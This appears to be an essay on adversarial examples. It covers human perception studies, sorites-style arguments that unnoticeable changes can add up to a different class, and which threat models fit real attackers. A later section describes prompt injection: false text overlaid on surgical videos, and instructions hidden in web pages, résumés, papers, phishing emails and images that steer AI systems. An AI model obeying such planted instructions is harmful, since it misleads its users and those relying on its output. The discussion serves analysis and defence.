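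The other examples in a session also affect the ratings. In the AdvPP and ACA experiments, people gave genuine photographs lower scores, perhaps because the more convincing fakes made them suspicious of every image. Qin and colleagues found the opposite effect with a louder attack, designed to survive the echoes of a room. The share of listeners who heard noise in unaltered speech fell from 19% to 6%, perhaps because the obvious noise in other clips made the clean ones stand out. An average rating of altered inputs therefore means little without the rating of unaltered inputs from the same session.

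Of the attacks tested, AdvPP produced the most authentic-looking images but fooled the classifier least often, and the attack that fooled it most often looked the least authentic. Reporting only one of these results for an attack would therefore be misleading. Automatic measures were poor substitutes for human ratings. GPT-4o, a 2024 language model that can also process images, gave AdvPP's images an average of +0.50 on the same scale, which is on the "real" side, while people gave them −0.52. The best of 15 similarity formulas rarely had a correlation above 0.3 with human ratings of individual images. The researchers estimate that paying participants for a full study of one attack costs about £215.

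Participants in *SCOOTER* did not name what the images showed, so their ratings don't show whether the content was still recognisable. An image can look obviously recoloured and still clearly show a lizard.

### Naming what is there

Researchers who attack speech systems often check whether an altered recording keeps its content by asking people to write down what they hear. Schönherr and colleagues had 22 people transcribe original and altered recordings in a soundproofed room. They got 12.59% of words wrong in the originals and 12.61% in the altered versions, and nobody wrote down the hidden command. Listeners in the same project usually rated the altered recordings below the originals, so the attack preserved the content well but left a difference that people could hear.

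*SirenAttack* (2019) used short spoken commands. Participants recognised 93.5% of the original clips and 92.0% of the altered ones, and none heard the command that the attacker had chosen. However, 38.5% found the altered clips a little noisy and another 10.5% found them noisy. The recognition rates support the claim that the clips kept their meaning, not the paper's claim that the attack is stealthy, and the reports of noise are evidence against stealth.

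People may also partly perceive something they cannot name. Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, dealt with this by asking three increasingly direct questions. For each altered clip, 25 people first said whether they heard anything abnormal, then whether they heard any words, and finally which of eight listed phrases they thought it contained. For five of the six clips, only one or two people chose the right phrase, when guessing would have produced about three, which is good evidence that the hidden phrase was unrecognisable. Yakura and Sakuma conclude that the clips "sound like mere noise" and are almost unnoticeable, but people can still easily notice noise even when they cannot recognise the phrase hidden in it.

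*Can you hear me now?* (2020) applies the same concern to synthetic sounds that speech recognisers accept as commands. Earlier researchers had played such sounds to people, asked what they heard, and concluded that nobody heard the hidden messages. The paper suggests that a more sensitive comparison might reveal an ability that these direct questions missed.

### When a forced choice moves but the name doesn't

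Two experiments on images looked for this kind of partial perception. Elsayed's group used perturbations of up to 32/255, which were easy to see and designed to fool several neural networks at once. The group showed 38 people pictures for only 63 to 71 milliseconds each, then asked them to choose between two classes, such as "cat" and "dog".

Visible noise could make any picture harder to recognise in so short a time. The researchers turned some perturbations upside down before adding them to the same pictures, to separate this effect from that of the pattern. A flipped perturbation contains the same values, so it has the same L0, L2 and L-infinity norms, but its features no longer line up with the picture. People made more mistakes when the perturbation was the right way up. In another condition, the picture belonged to neither of the two classes people could choose from. They chose the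 class the perturbation was aimed at more than half the time.

In the experiment, some patterns that mislead networks also misled people who saw the pictures only briefly. People with unlimited time still saw the pictures as their original class.

In a 2023 study in Nature Communications, Veerabadran and colleagues removed the tight time limit and used much smaller perturbations, in some cases no more than 2/255. In one version of the task, people saw two copies of a picture, one altered to make a network answer "cat" and the other altered towards a different class. They had to say which looked more like a cat, although neither did. People chose the copy aimed at "cat" reliably more often than the 50% expected if the perturbations had no effect on them.

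The effect is compatible with everybody naming the picture correctly. Suppose the picture shows a vase, and a viewer's impression of how vase-like and how cat-like it is varies a little from one look to the next. Let the vase impression be five standard deviations stronger than the cat impression on average, and let the perturbation strengthen the cat impression by 0.2 standard deviations. The two questions then give very different results:

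- *What is this?* The viewer answers "cat" only if the cat impression happens to exceed the vase impression. The probability rises from Φ(−5/√2), about 0.02%, to Φ(−4.8/√2), about 0.03%.
- *Which copy is more like a cat?* Both copies show the same vase, so the vase impression cancels out. The viewer picks the copy aimed at "cat" with probability Φ(0.2/√2), or about 56%.

These numbers are invented, but they show why the forced choice is so much more sensitive than naming. People name the picture differently only if the perturbation outweighs everything else in it, whereas their choice between the copies depends only on the small difference between the two. A 55% preference is still easy to miss, because an experimenter would need about 600 independent answers for an 80% chance of detecting it, four times as many as for a 60% preference.

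The result suggests that people perceive something in small perturbations, even if they feel that they are guessing. A viewer who could not tell the two copies apart would choose the one aimed at "cat" only about half the time, and viewers chose it more often than that. But the perturbations do not fool people in the way they fool a network, since people still recognize the vase that the network classifies as a cat.

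### Reading altered text

Readers can usually see that two versions of a text differ, so researchers ask whether the meaning has stayed the same, whether the new version reads naturally, and whether it looks as if a computer has tampered with it.

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), Morris and colleagues examined synonym-replacement attacks that rely on automatic similarity scores. Human judges found that the altered passages often failed to preserve the meaning, and 38% contained new grammatical errors. When the researchers raised the similarity thresholds to agree better with human judgement, the attacks' success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points. Much of the apparent success had come from sentences that had changed in meaning or no longer read like normal English.

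An average rating of preserved meaning can hide the cases that matter. If readers give three quarters of the altered reviews 5 out of 5 and the rest 1, the average is 4, even though a quarter of the reviews may now say the opposite of the originals. For a program that sorts reviews by sentiment, it is safer to ask readers whether each altered review is positive or negative.

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy surveyed 378 people for *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023). They asked separately about the label, whether a computer had altered the text, and which words it had changed. They concluded that existing word-replacement attacks would be impractical wherever people check the text, and that smaller studies had been too optimistic.

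As with images, a test of whether people notice tampering needs unaltered texts for comparison, because genuine online reviews also contain many clumsy sentences. An attack on a review site only has to go unnoticed by readers who haven't seen the original, as long as they still understand the review as its author intended.

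## Whether many unnoticeable changes can add up to a different class

In most of these experiments, people compared an altered input with the original it came from. An attacker could also alter the altered copy again. A viewer may be unable to tell the original from the first copy, or the first copy from the second, and still see at once that the second copy differs from the original.

A relation is *transitive* if it holds between A and C whenever it holds between A and B and between B and C. "Is taller than" is transitive, because if Ann is taller than Bob and Bob is taller than Carl, then Ann is taller than Carl. If "is indistinguishable from" is not transitive, a long enough series of unnoticeable changes might turn an image of a cat into an image of a dog.

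### Doubling the brightness in eight steps

Weber's law, named after the nineteenth-century physiologist Ernst Weber, states that the smallest difference people notice is a fixed proportion of the level they start from. Suppose that for lamps the proportion is 10%, so a viewer notices a difference only if one lamp is at least 10% brighter than the other. Now line up nine lamps, each about 9% brighter than the last:

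100, 109, 119, 130, 141, 154, 168, 183, 200

In a row of lamps where each is slightly brighter than the one before, nobody can tell any lamp from its neighbour. But the third is 19% brighter than the first, a difference anyone can see, and the last is twice as bright as the first. Smaller steps can also double the brightness if there are more of them, such as 70 steps of 1% each.

Any rule that labels the first lamp "dim" and the last one "bright" must switch labels somewhere along the row. A cut-off at 150 separates the lamps at 141 and 154, which look alike to everyone. Moving the cut-off only changes which pair it separates. If a large group of people votes on each lamp, the majority must also switch from "dim" to "bright" at some point, so a classifier that always agreed with the majority would still separate two lamps that nobody can tell apart.

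Philosophers call this kind of puzzle a sorites, from the Greek word for a heap. Taking one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, yet taking them all does. Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov (2015), in *Classificatory Sorites, Probabilistic Supervenience, and Rule-Making*, study the puzzle for any system that responds consistently to inputs, living or not. They prove that two assumptions can't both be true:

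- *Tolerance*: the system gives the same response to any two inputs that are close enough.
- *Connectedness*: a chain of such close inputs joins two inputs that get different responses.

The conflict arises for any fixed meaning of "close", including a norm bound, so it doesn't depend on human eyesight. If each step changes each pixel value by at most 8/255, an attacker can turn any image into any other of the same size in 32 steps. Any classifier that uses two or more labels must therefore give different labels to some pair of images within 8/255 of each other.

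The proof also covers systems whose responses vary, if we treat the probability of each response as the output. A classifier's confidence in "bright" could rise from 0% to 100% in eight equal steps of 12.5 percentage points. That is less troubling than a sudden jump, but the label with the higher probability still changes somewhere along the way.

### What people can tell and what inputs share

In 1990 the philosopher Timothy Williamson defined this kind of sameness in terms of knowledge. Two inputs are *indiscriminable* to a person at a given time if the person cannot then acquire or use the relevant kind of knowledge that they are distinct. The knowledge must be of the relevant kind because a viewer may have read on the boxes that two lamps differ but be unable to see the difference. Like a well-described discrimination test, the definition specifies an observer and an occasion.

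Two inputs are *indiscernible* if they have exactly the same features. This relation is transitive, because if A has exactly the same features as B, and B has exactly the same features as C, then A has exactly the same features as C. The lamps at 100 and 109 are indiscriminable but not indiscernible, since they differ in brightness.

Kamberov (2024), in *Golyadkin's Torment*, shows that the two relations can coincide only if indiscriminability is transitive. He also describes a looser connection, in which inputs are indiscriminable if they share at least one feature. Suppose A has features 1 and 2, B has 2 and 3, and C has 3 and 4. Then A is indiscriminable from B, and B from C, but A and C share no features. Every indiscriminability relation can be described this way mathematically, but whether anything in the brain corresponds to such a description is an open question.

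### Adversarial Doppelgängers

*Doppelgängers and Adversarial Vulnerability* (Kamberov, 2025) applies Williamson's definition to classifiers. A *Doppelgänger* of an input is a different input that the observer can't discriminate from it. If a classifier labels the two inputs differently, both are *adversarial Doppelgängers*. This definition doesn't depend on the correct label, so it doesn't determine which of the two labels is wrong.

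His example is a pair of cat pictures that a network labels "tabby" and "Persian", although he says most people can't tell them apart. He considers such pairs very different from the vast majority of known adversarial examples, which he says people can easily tell apart from the originals.

He measures how far apart two inputs are by counting steps. If n is the smallest number of steps in a chain of Doppelgängers from x to y, their perceptual distance is

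d(x, y) = n / (1 + n).

An input is at distance 0 from itself and ½ from each of its Doppelgängers. The lamps at 100 and 200 are at distance 8/9, because doubling the brightness takes at least eight steps of less than 10%. If no chain joins two inputs, the distance is 1. Unlike a norm, this distance doesn't measure how much the pixels change. The striped image shifted by one pixel could be a single step from the original if the observer can't tell them apart, even though the shift has the largest possible norm.

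Kamberov's main negative result is that if chains join all the inputs to one another, every classifier that uses two or more labels has adversarial Doppelgängers. If a chain runs from an input the classifier labels "cat" to one it labels something else, the label must change from "cat" between two neighbours somewhere along the chain. The observer can't discriminate neighbours in the chain, so those two are adversarial Doppelgängers. The same argument works for every label the classifier uses.

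If chains of unnoticeable changes don't connect all the inputs, the inputs fall into separate groups, with chains only between members of the same group. A classifier without adversarial Doppelgängers must give every input in a group the same label, so one that uses m labels exists exactly when there are at least m groups. For example, if the inputs are lamps of every brightness from 100 to 200 except those between 140 and 160, the gap is about 14%, too large for an unnoticeable change to cross. A classifier that changes its label only at that gap has no adversarial Doppelgängers.

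A fully robust classifier may still be inaccurate. Three groups can be divided between two classes in three ways, and at most one of these matches the correct division. If the correct class boundary runs through a group, every fully robust classifier will make mistakes.

The negative result also doesn't show that adversarial Doppelgängers are common. With all the lamps present and a cut-off at 150, only those between about 136 and 165 have a Doppelgänger with the other label, which is 29% of the range. A rule that switched between "dim" and "bright" at every 1% increase would give every lamp such a Doppelgänger. Kamberov notes that the share of inputs affected limits how often such an attack can succeed. He is right that "robust training" can't remove every pair of Doppelgängers with different labels if chains join all the inputs, but it could still make these pairs much rarer.

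He also proves that, under some conditions, a sufficiently accurate classifier makes only this kind of mistake. Suppose Doppelgängers always share the same correct label, and an input together with its Doppelgängers always makes up at least 1% of its class. A classifier that gets more than 99% of each class right can't mislabel an input and all its Doppelgängers, so every input it gets wrong has a Doppelgänger it gets right. This result probably has little practical use for photographs. The near-copies of one cat picture are a tiny fraction of all possible cat pictures, so a classifier would have to be almost perfect for the result to apply.

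### Can things look the same without being transitive?

Some philosophers deny that such chains exist, at least for how things look. Delia Graff, later Delia Graff Fara, argued this in her thesis, *The Phenomena of Vagueness* (1997), and in an article, *Phenomenal Continua and the Sorites* (2001). It could seem possible to line up thirty colour patches from red to orange so that each looks the same as the next. It also seems a truism that if two patches look the same and one looks red, so does the other. But applying the truism 29 times implies that the orange patch looks red. Most philosophers concluded that looking the same isn't transitive, but she kept the truism and denied that such a row could exist.

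People believe in the row partly because they imagine comparing the patches two at a time. But patch 15 may look slightly different beside patch 14 than it does beside patch 16. If so, the results of the two comparisons can't be combined.

Graff also discusses an imaginary observer who can't distinguish the positions of two clock hands less than 90 degrees apart. If a clock had three see-through hands, with a red one at twelve o'clock, a yellow one at two and a blue one at four, the yellow hand should look to this observer to be in the same place as the red one, making orange, and in the same place as the blue one, making green. But the red and blue hands are far enough apart to appear in different places, so the yellow hand would appear to be in two places at once. Graff concludes that no such observer is possible. Since her opponents hold that our own vision differs from this observer's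 only in degree, she rejects their account of our vision too.

Crispin Wright had argued for the other side, and a colour spectrum can illustrate his argument. Suppose every strip of the spectrum narrower than two millimetres looks uniform, and the spectrum is cut into strips slightly narrower than one millimetre. Any two neighbouring strips together look uniform, so they look the same as each other, yet the two ends of the spectrum look different. Graff accepts this reasoning but questions its premises. A spectrum that seems continuous may really look like a million narrow stripes, each very slightly different from the next, without our noticing. *Perceptual Indiscriminability* (de Clercq and Horsten, 2004) defends Wright's proof against her.

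This dispute matters less for classifiers than it first appears. Graff distinguishes between two things looking the same and only seeming to look the same, which happens when a viewer doesn't notice a difference in how they look. On her account, the hour hand of a clock may look slightly different from one minute to the next, but the viewer notices a change only after several minutes. The unnoticed differences still add up to a noticed one. That is enough for Kamberov's result, because Williamson's definition concerns what a person can know.

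But her distinction weakens one criticism of classifiers. A classifier that separates two images people can't tell apart may be responding to a difference that affects how the images look to people without their noticing it. In Veerabadran's experiments, people slightly preferred the copy aimed at "cat", which is compatible with this.

### Chains produced by a cut-off

A sceptic could also object that the experimenter creates the non-transitivity. Suppose a researcher calls two images indistinguishable if people pick out the altered one in fewer than 75% of side-by-side trials. If d′ is 0.6 between A and B, and also between B and C, people are right 66% of the time about each pair. For A and C, d′ is 1.2 and people are right 80% of the time. The relation isn't transitive, but only because small amounts of sensitivity add up and the researcher has imposed a cutoff.

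If "indistinguishable" instead meant a d′ of exactly zero, the relation would be transitive under this model, because two differences of zero add up to zero. Kamberov points out that research on visual metamers, which are physically different colours or images that look identical, assumes transitivity.

The objection is right about where the chain comes from, but it doesn't help anyone who needs evidence, because every tested claim of indistinguishability involves a margin above zero, and a relation with a margin can form chains. Definitions based on closeness have the same problem, since two changes that are each within an LPIPS threshold can together exceed it. Having the same correct label doesn't have this problem, provided each input has exactly one correct label. If A and B have the same label, and B and C do too, then so do A and C.

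### Whether real images form chains

A series of unnoticeable changes can link two noticeably different lamps, but this doesn't prove that such a series can link photographs of different classes. Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov stress that this connectedness is an assumption, and Kamberov's condition for a robust classifier can hold only if that assumption is false.

If an attacker may submit any image file, many unnoticeable changes can almost certainly add up to a different class. Suppose every colour value in a photograph of a cat moves towards the matching value in a photograph of a dog, by 1/255 at a time. The cat becomes the dog after at most 255 steps, and people rarely notice a change of 1/255 in ordinary viewing. Goodfellow's closest 4 and 9 would need about 194 steps.

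Even if a defender restricts the inputs to natural photographs, which would exclude the double exposures in the middle of this chain, small changes may still add up to a different class. For example, a camera could pan slowly from a bird to a bicycle. Each frame would be an ordinary photograph and almost identical to the next, but the first would show only the bird and the last only the bicycle. The frames in between would show half a bird, an empty lawn or part of a wheel.

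A "don't know" label doesn't remove the change either, because the classifier must switch from "bird" to "don't know" between two frames that nobody can tell apart. Kamberov warns that an extra label for unfamiliar data can create adversarial Doppelgängers in this way. But a switch to "don't know" is much less serious than a switch to "bicycle", and a wide enough band of "don't know" answers can keep any "bird" frame from being next to a "bicycle" frame. The contest that Brown's group proposed treats abstaining this way.

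### Consistent requirements

A robustness requirement can avoid the conflict by covering only clear cases and their Doppelgängers. Suppose everyone agrees that lamps up to 120 are dim and lamps of 170 or more are bright. Lamps indistinguishable from a clearly dim one go up to almost 132, and lamps indistinguishable from a clearly bright one go down to just above 154.5. A cut-off at 150 classifies all of these lamps correctly. It still puts 149 and 151 in different classes, but the requirement doesn't apply to them because neither is indistinguishable from a clear case. The limits of 120 and 170 are somewhat arbitrary. Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov regard such arbitrariness as the main feature of rules for soritical cases, and argue that it creates no logical problem.

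A definition can also let the permitted change shrink near the boundary. If the boundary is at 150, a lamp at 140 could be allowed to change by just under 10, and a lamp at 149 by just under 1. Such steps approach 150 but never cross it. But near the boundary, the requirement no longer covers every change that people fail to notice.

Most robustness research avoids long chains more simply, by measuring every change from a fixed starting point. Zhang and Evans define the set of adversarial examples relative to one "seed" input x₀ and its label y₀. Every x in the set must be within ε of x₀ itself, so two steps of size ε in the same direction end outside the set. For the lamp at 100, a 10% limit requires the answer "dim" for every lamp below 110 but doesn't cover the lamp at 119, even though nobody can tell 119 from 109.

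A fixed starting point doesn't rule out the conflict described earlier. The 4 and the 9 differ by 0.76, so with a bound of 0.4, some images are close enough to count as similar to both. To prevent such overlaps, starting points with different labels must be at least three steps apart on Kamberov's count or, with a norm bound, more than 2ε apart.

A definition can therefore consistently require an adversarial example to be indistinguishable from a particular starting point with a known label, provided that starting points from different classes are far enough apart. But no classifier that uses more than one label can treat all indistinguishable pairs alike if chains of such pairs connect its inputs. The same limit applies to label propagation. Researchers can copy the label of a human-labelled photograph to nearby images, but if they keep copying it from those images to their neighbours, they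 will eventually label the image of the dog "cat".

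## Which kind of similarity real attackers need

A definition can measure every change from a fixed starting input, but a real attacker may not have one. A spammer, for example, can write each message from scratch. Gilmer and colleagues describe five rules for what an attacker may submit, which differ in whether there is a starting input and in who, if anyone, looks at the result.

| Rule | Starting point | Who looks at the result | Example |
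|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable | a random item that the attacker has to use | someone who compares it with the original | none they found compelling |
| Content-preserving | a random item that the attacker has to use | people who must still recognise the content | a pirated boxing match |
| Non-suspicious | none required | someone who would object if it seemed unnatural | a voice command played near a listener |
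| Content-constrained | none required | the reader of a spam message, but nobody for malware | spam, malware |
| Unconstrained | none required | nobody who could stop the attack | a stolen phone |

### Matching the rules to attackers

People who watch a pirated boxing match want the attack on the copyright filter to succeed. They tolerate odd cropping or a wide border as long as they can follow the fight, so an obvious change does the pirate little harm. Someone who posts an intimate picture to harass the person in it also has to preserve the content, so that the victim is recognisable. The people who see that picture are neither helping the attacker nor looking for signs of tampering.

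A spammer needs the reader to understand the advertisement. A malware author needs the program to work, and nobody judges what it looks like. Gilmer and colleagues find it implausible that malware authors would limit themselves to small changes to a randomly chosen malicious program.

A hidden voice command has to sound innocent only if somebody is in the room and the device doesn't confirm the command aloud. An attacker who doesn't mind the device answering aloud probably doesn't mind a strange noise either. Gilmer and colleagues leave open how much less suspicious a nearly clean recording would be than a short burst of unintelligible sound. A thief with a stolen phone has even more freedom, and can show its face-recognition camera anything.

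### Why the stop sign fits badly

Papers that present small perturbations as a security problem often use the example of a stop sign altered so that a self-driving car misreads it. The attacker has to start from an existing sign. But passers-by don't compare the sign with how it looked before, and many real signs have stickers and scratches.

Gilmer and colleagues accept that subtlety would sometimes help this attacker, but point out that almost any change to the sign or its surroundings would work. The attacker could knock the sign over without knowing any machine learning, and no classifier can recognise a sign that isn't visible. A safe car already has to cope with blown-down signs and pedestrians wearing shirts with road signs on them. *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review* (2018), an essay on their paper, puts the stop sign under the non-suspicious rule, which makes sense if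 the attacker wants the obstruction to look accidental.

*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) acknowledges that attacks on physical objects often produce "obvious or even strange visual patterns". It claims to present the first physical attack that stays within a small L-infinity bound and reduces a classifier's accuracy to zero. This is evidence that such an attack is possible, but not that someone trying to cause a crash would need it.

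Two other common examples, licence plates and bank cheques, have a different problem, because an indistinguishable change works against the attacker by helping a human reviewer correct the machine. If a camera misreads a subtly altered plate, an official who checks the photograph will read the correct number. A teller who compares a cheque with the transaction will likewise see the correct amount. An indistinguishable change is most useful when people see the altered input but don't repeat the classifier's task, or do so too late.

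### Ad blockers and shared photographs

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need indistinguishable changes, and found no compelling example. A few months later, Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2018), in *AdVersarial*, replied that ad blocking was one. They altered advertisements, labels or other web content to fool seven programs that recognise advertisements by their appearance.

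They give three reasons why the usual rules are "entirely appropriate" here. The blocker runs on the user's computer, so an advertising network can download a copy and study it. The network has to show a particular advertisement and can't keep trying new ones until one gets through. And the user should be unaware of the attack.

The first two reasons are convincing, but the third supports a weaker rule. Users haven't seen the original advertisement, so a faint pattern in the background could pass as part of the design. The advertiser has seen the original and might complain about visible damage, but could also approve a slightly different version. An advertising network therefore needs to preserve the message and avoid suspicion, and it benefits from staying close to the original.

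*The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) describes an attacker who spreads harmless pictures with small changes that make a safety filter classify them as unsafe. An AI service then refuses requests that include these pictures. The paper requires the changes to be imperceptible so that users don't notice the tampering and keep sharing the pictures. That is a clear reason to hide the changes, but most users will see only the altered copy, so it has to look ordinary to them, and ordinary pictures online often have visible compression marks.

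People who alter their own photographs to stop an image generator from learning their face come closer to fitting the rule that the altered image must be indistinguishable from the original. They start from a specific photo and need the copy to look similar to it, but they can decide how much change to accept. Someone worried about misuse might prefer a noticeably altered copy to an unprotected one.

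### Altered medical images

Balli and colleagues care about imperceptible changes to an X-ray scan because these keep the content the same, not because an attacker wants to hide.

*Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) simulated an attacker who does. The researchers added false text to surgical videos and asked four AI models what the videos showed. In one experiment, ten clips showed bleeding and the added text indicated there was none. Some versions of the text were conspicuous, while others imitated the information that surgical equipment normally displays.

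| Model | Correct with no attack | Conspicuous text | Text like device information | Small red text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 57% | 90% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 77% | 93% | 87% |
| GPT-o4-mini-high | 80% | 50% | 50% | 73% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 100% | 42% | 58% | 88% |

Ten clips are too few to be sure of the smaller differences, but the disguised text clearly misled some of the models. The conspicuous text did at least as much damage to every model. The disguised versions follow the non-suspicious rule, since anyone can see the text and the attacker only needs it to look as if it belongs there. The accuracy figures don't measure whether a surgeon would have been suspicious.

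A surgeon might not see the text. Zhang and colleagues consider the connection between the camera equipment and the AI model a likely point of attack. If the surgeon's screen receives the original video, nobody looks at the altered version, so the attacker has no reason to disguise the alteration.

### Instructions hidden from readers

The best-documented recent cases involve written instructions that an AI system reads but a person looking at the page doesn't notice. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026), Google and the security company Forcepoint both found such instructions on public web pages. Some were pranks and others were malicious. Google measured a 32% rise in malicious ones between November 2025 and February 2026, but neither company found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

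Search Engine Journal's *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* lists further cases. In July 2025, journalists found research papers with hidden instructions telling AI reviewers to be positive. A study published in May 2026 found hidden instructions in about 1% of 196,682 résumés. In July 2026, a court sanctioned a man suing a surgery group in Connecticut for hiding instructions to AI models in a court filing. In October, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Barracuda had found emails meant to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant.

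On an ordinary screen, a page with a hidden instruction can look exactly like the same page without it, so some of these attacks may pass a discrimination test. But the attackers don't need to pass one. A job applicant who hides an instruction in a résumé also wrote the visible text and could have changed any part of it. The employer has no earlier version to compare it with, so the applicant only needs the employer to notice nothing odd.

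The evidence on instructions hidden in images comes from laboratory experiments. In *Image-based Prompt Injection*, Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026) placed instructions in ordinary photographs while trying to keep the text inconspicuous, and changed the behaviour of GPT-4-turbo, an older OpenAI model, in up to 64% of attempts. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites a 67% success rate against agents that browse the web by looking at pages. Those attacks changed less than 5% of a page's pixels, which the survey describes as imperceptible. Whether such changes need to be inconspicuous depends on whether someone is supervising the agent, because the owner of an agent that browses alone may never see the page.

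### What phishing victims notice

A phishing page imitates a real website to steal passwords or other private information. It has to get past an automatic detector and then persuade a person, who may remember what the real site looks like. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) tested the second step with 470 people. Half judged ordinary phishing pages and half judged phishing pages that had fooled a detector, with genuine pages mixed in for both groups.

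| Phishing pages | People who recognised them as phishing |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51% |
| Altered by the researchers, with added typing errors | 85% |
| Altered by the researchers in three other ways | 50–56% |
| Real pages that had evaded a security company's detector | 63% |

The participants knew that the study was about phishing, so people would probably do worse in everyday life. One of the three other changes was a new background image, which alters far more of the page than a typing error. Only 3 of the 89 comments the researchers analysed about those pages mentioned it. A typing error can reveal an attack even when a much larger visual change goes unmentioned, because people associate spelling mistakes with fraud. People who said they often visited a company's website were slightly more likely to misjudge pages under its name.

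Real phishers make visible changes too. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2024) collected about 451,000 real phishing pages and examined 6,000 cases that detectors had missed. Some attackers had removed a logo or changed its colour.

Gilmer and colleagues' finding therefore holds for these later cases. Many attackers benefit if nobody notices anything wrong, but none needs a result that people cannot tell from an original. Other reviews also give reasons to doubt that the usual assumptions describe real attackers. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) found that academics had carried out some supposedly real-world attacks without malice, and that it was unclear who else would want to carry them out. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial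 Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites earlier researchers who found no concrete evidence that any real attacker had used gradients to evade programs that detect intruders on computer networks.

This evidence is biased because people are less likely to document attacks they don't notice. It therefore doesn't show that nobody uses subtle perturbations. But anyone who claims that attackers *need* them should describe at least one plausible case.

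### What subtlety is worth

Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less noticeable attack may last longer before somebody discovers it. Suppose each person who sees an altered picture has the same independent chance of noticing something wrong and reporting it. If that chance is 5%, the probability that none of 100 viewers reports the picture is only 0.6%. The probability rises to 37% if the chance is 1%, and to 90% if it is 0.1%. An attacker who needs a picture to circulate widely therefore has a strong reason to make it less suspicious, even when most viewers already miss the change. But the benefit grows gradually, and it depends on what people notice when they don't have the original to compare.

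They also mention deniability. Faint noise in a photograph could pass for compression damage, but a hidden sentence is hard to explain as an accident once somebody finds it. Some of the researchers who had hidden instructions in their papers said they were traps for reviewers who relied on AI. Zhicheng Lin, who analysed 18 of the manuscripts, rejected this explanation because the instructions asked for favourable reviews.

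Another reason to study small perturbations doesn't depend on whether attackers use them. Goodfellow argues in Gilmer and colleagues' paper that basic research on them may later help with security. The norm-bounded problem was meant to be a simple one whose solution would carry over to harder ones, but this had not happened by 2018. That is a reason to doubt defences against small perturbations as security measures, but researchers can still learn how networks recognise images from the errors these perturbations cause.

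A defence can also make a classifier less accurate on ordinary inputs, so anyone who claims a security benefit has to weigh it against that loss. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which one defended model was worth using only if attackers of the assumed kind supplied at least 7.1% of the inputs. That is the break-even point because the defence gained about 13 times as much accuracy under attack as it lost on ordinary inputs. Whether attackers would supply that many inputs depends on the system.

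### What a threat model should state

A threat model is a description of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) defines one formally as a pair (d, ε). The function d measures how far a change to a given input threatens its correct label, and ε is the largest value allowed. This covers the starting point and the content, but it doesn't include the people who will see the result. If similarity is part of the threat model, it should state four things:

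- **The starting point.** Does the attacker have to use a particular input, or can they choose one or make a new one?
- **The observer.** Who sees or hears the result, for how long, and do they want the attack to succeed? For malware, the answer may be that nobody does.
- **The comparison available.** Does the observer have the original, remember something like it, or have only a general idea of what is normal?
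- **The content to be kept.** What must the input still show, say or do for the attack to be worthwhile?

The advertising network starts with one client's advertisement. Users see the altered version briefly and without the original, while the client can compare the two. The product, the price and any legally required label must stay readable. Researchers could show users one advertisement at a time, some altered and some not, and ask whether anything looks wrong. They could ask clients whether the altered version is close enough to the one they supplied, and ask both groups what product it advertises. A norm bound might help generate the test images, but researchers would use the answers to judge whether the bound was set at the right level.
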